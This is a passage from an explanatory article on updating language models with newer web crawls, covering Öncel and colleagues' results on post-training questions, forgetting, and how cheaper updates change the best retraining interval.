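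In another of their tests, the six models also improved on questions drawn from pages published after all the training text. They gained 2.8 points on average, about two thirds of the gain on the main set. Öncel and colleagues take this as evidence that the models had not just memorised pages. It also means that much of the improvement came from something other than new facts, such as more recent background knowledge or a better ability to answer this kind of question. Search is the better-supported way to supply a specific new fact.

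The absence of forgetting may not last either. Öncel and colleagues attribute it to overlap between crawls, since only 30% to 40% of the web addresses in each crawl are new and the model can review older material from the rest. But Li and colleagues used monthly crawls from the same archive and also removed duplicates only within each month, and their models still forgot older pages after a few years of updates without deliberate replay. Eighteen months is probably too short for this forgetting to appear.

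Cheaper updates make it worthwhile to retrain more often. In the earlier formula, the best interval is proportional to the square root of the cost of retraining. If an update cost a hundredth as much as training from scratch and worked equally well, the best interval would be a tenth as long, or about ten weeks instead of two years. The total cost would fall by less than the number of training tokens, however. Öncel and colleagues recommend updating the base model before it learns to follow instructions, so the owner has to repeat the instruction training and the safety and quality checks for every new version.
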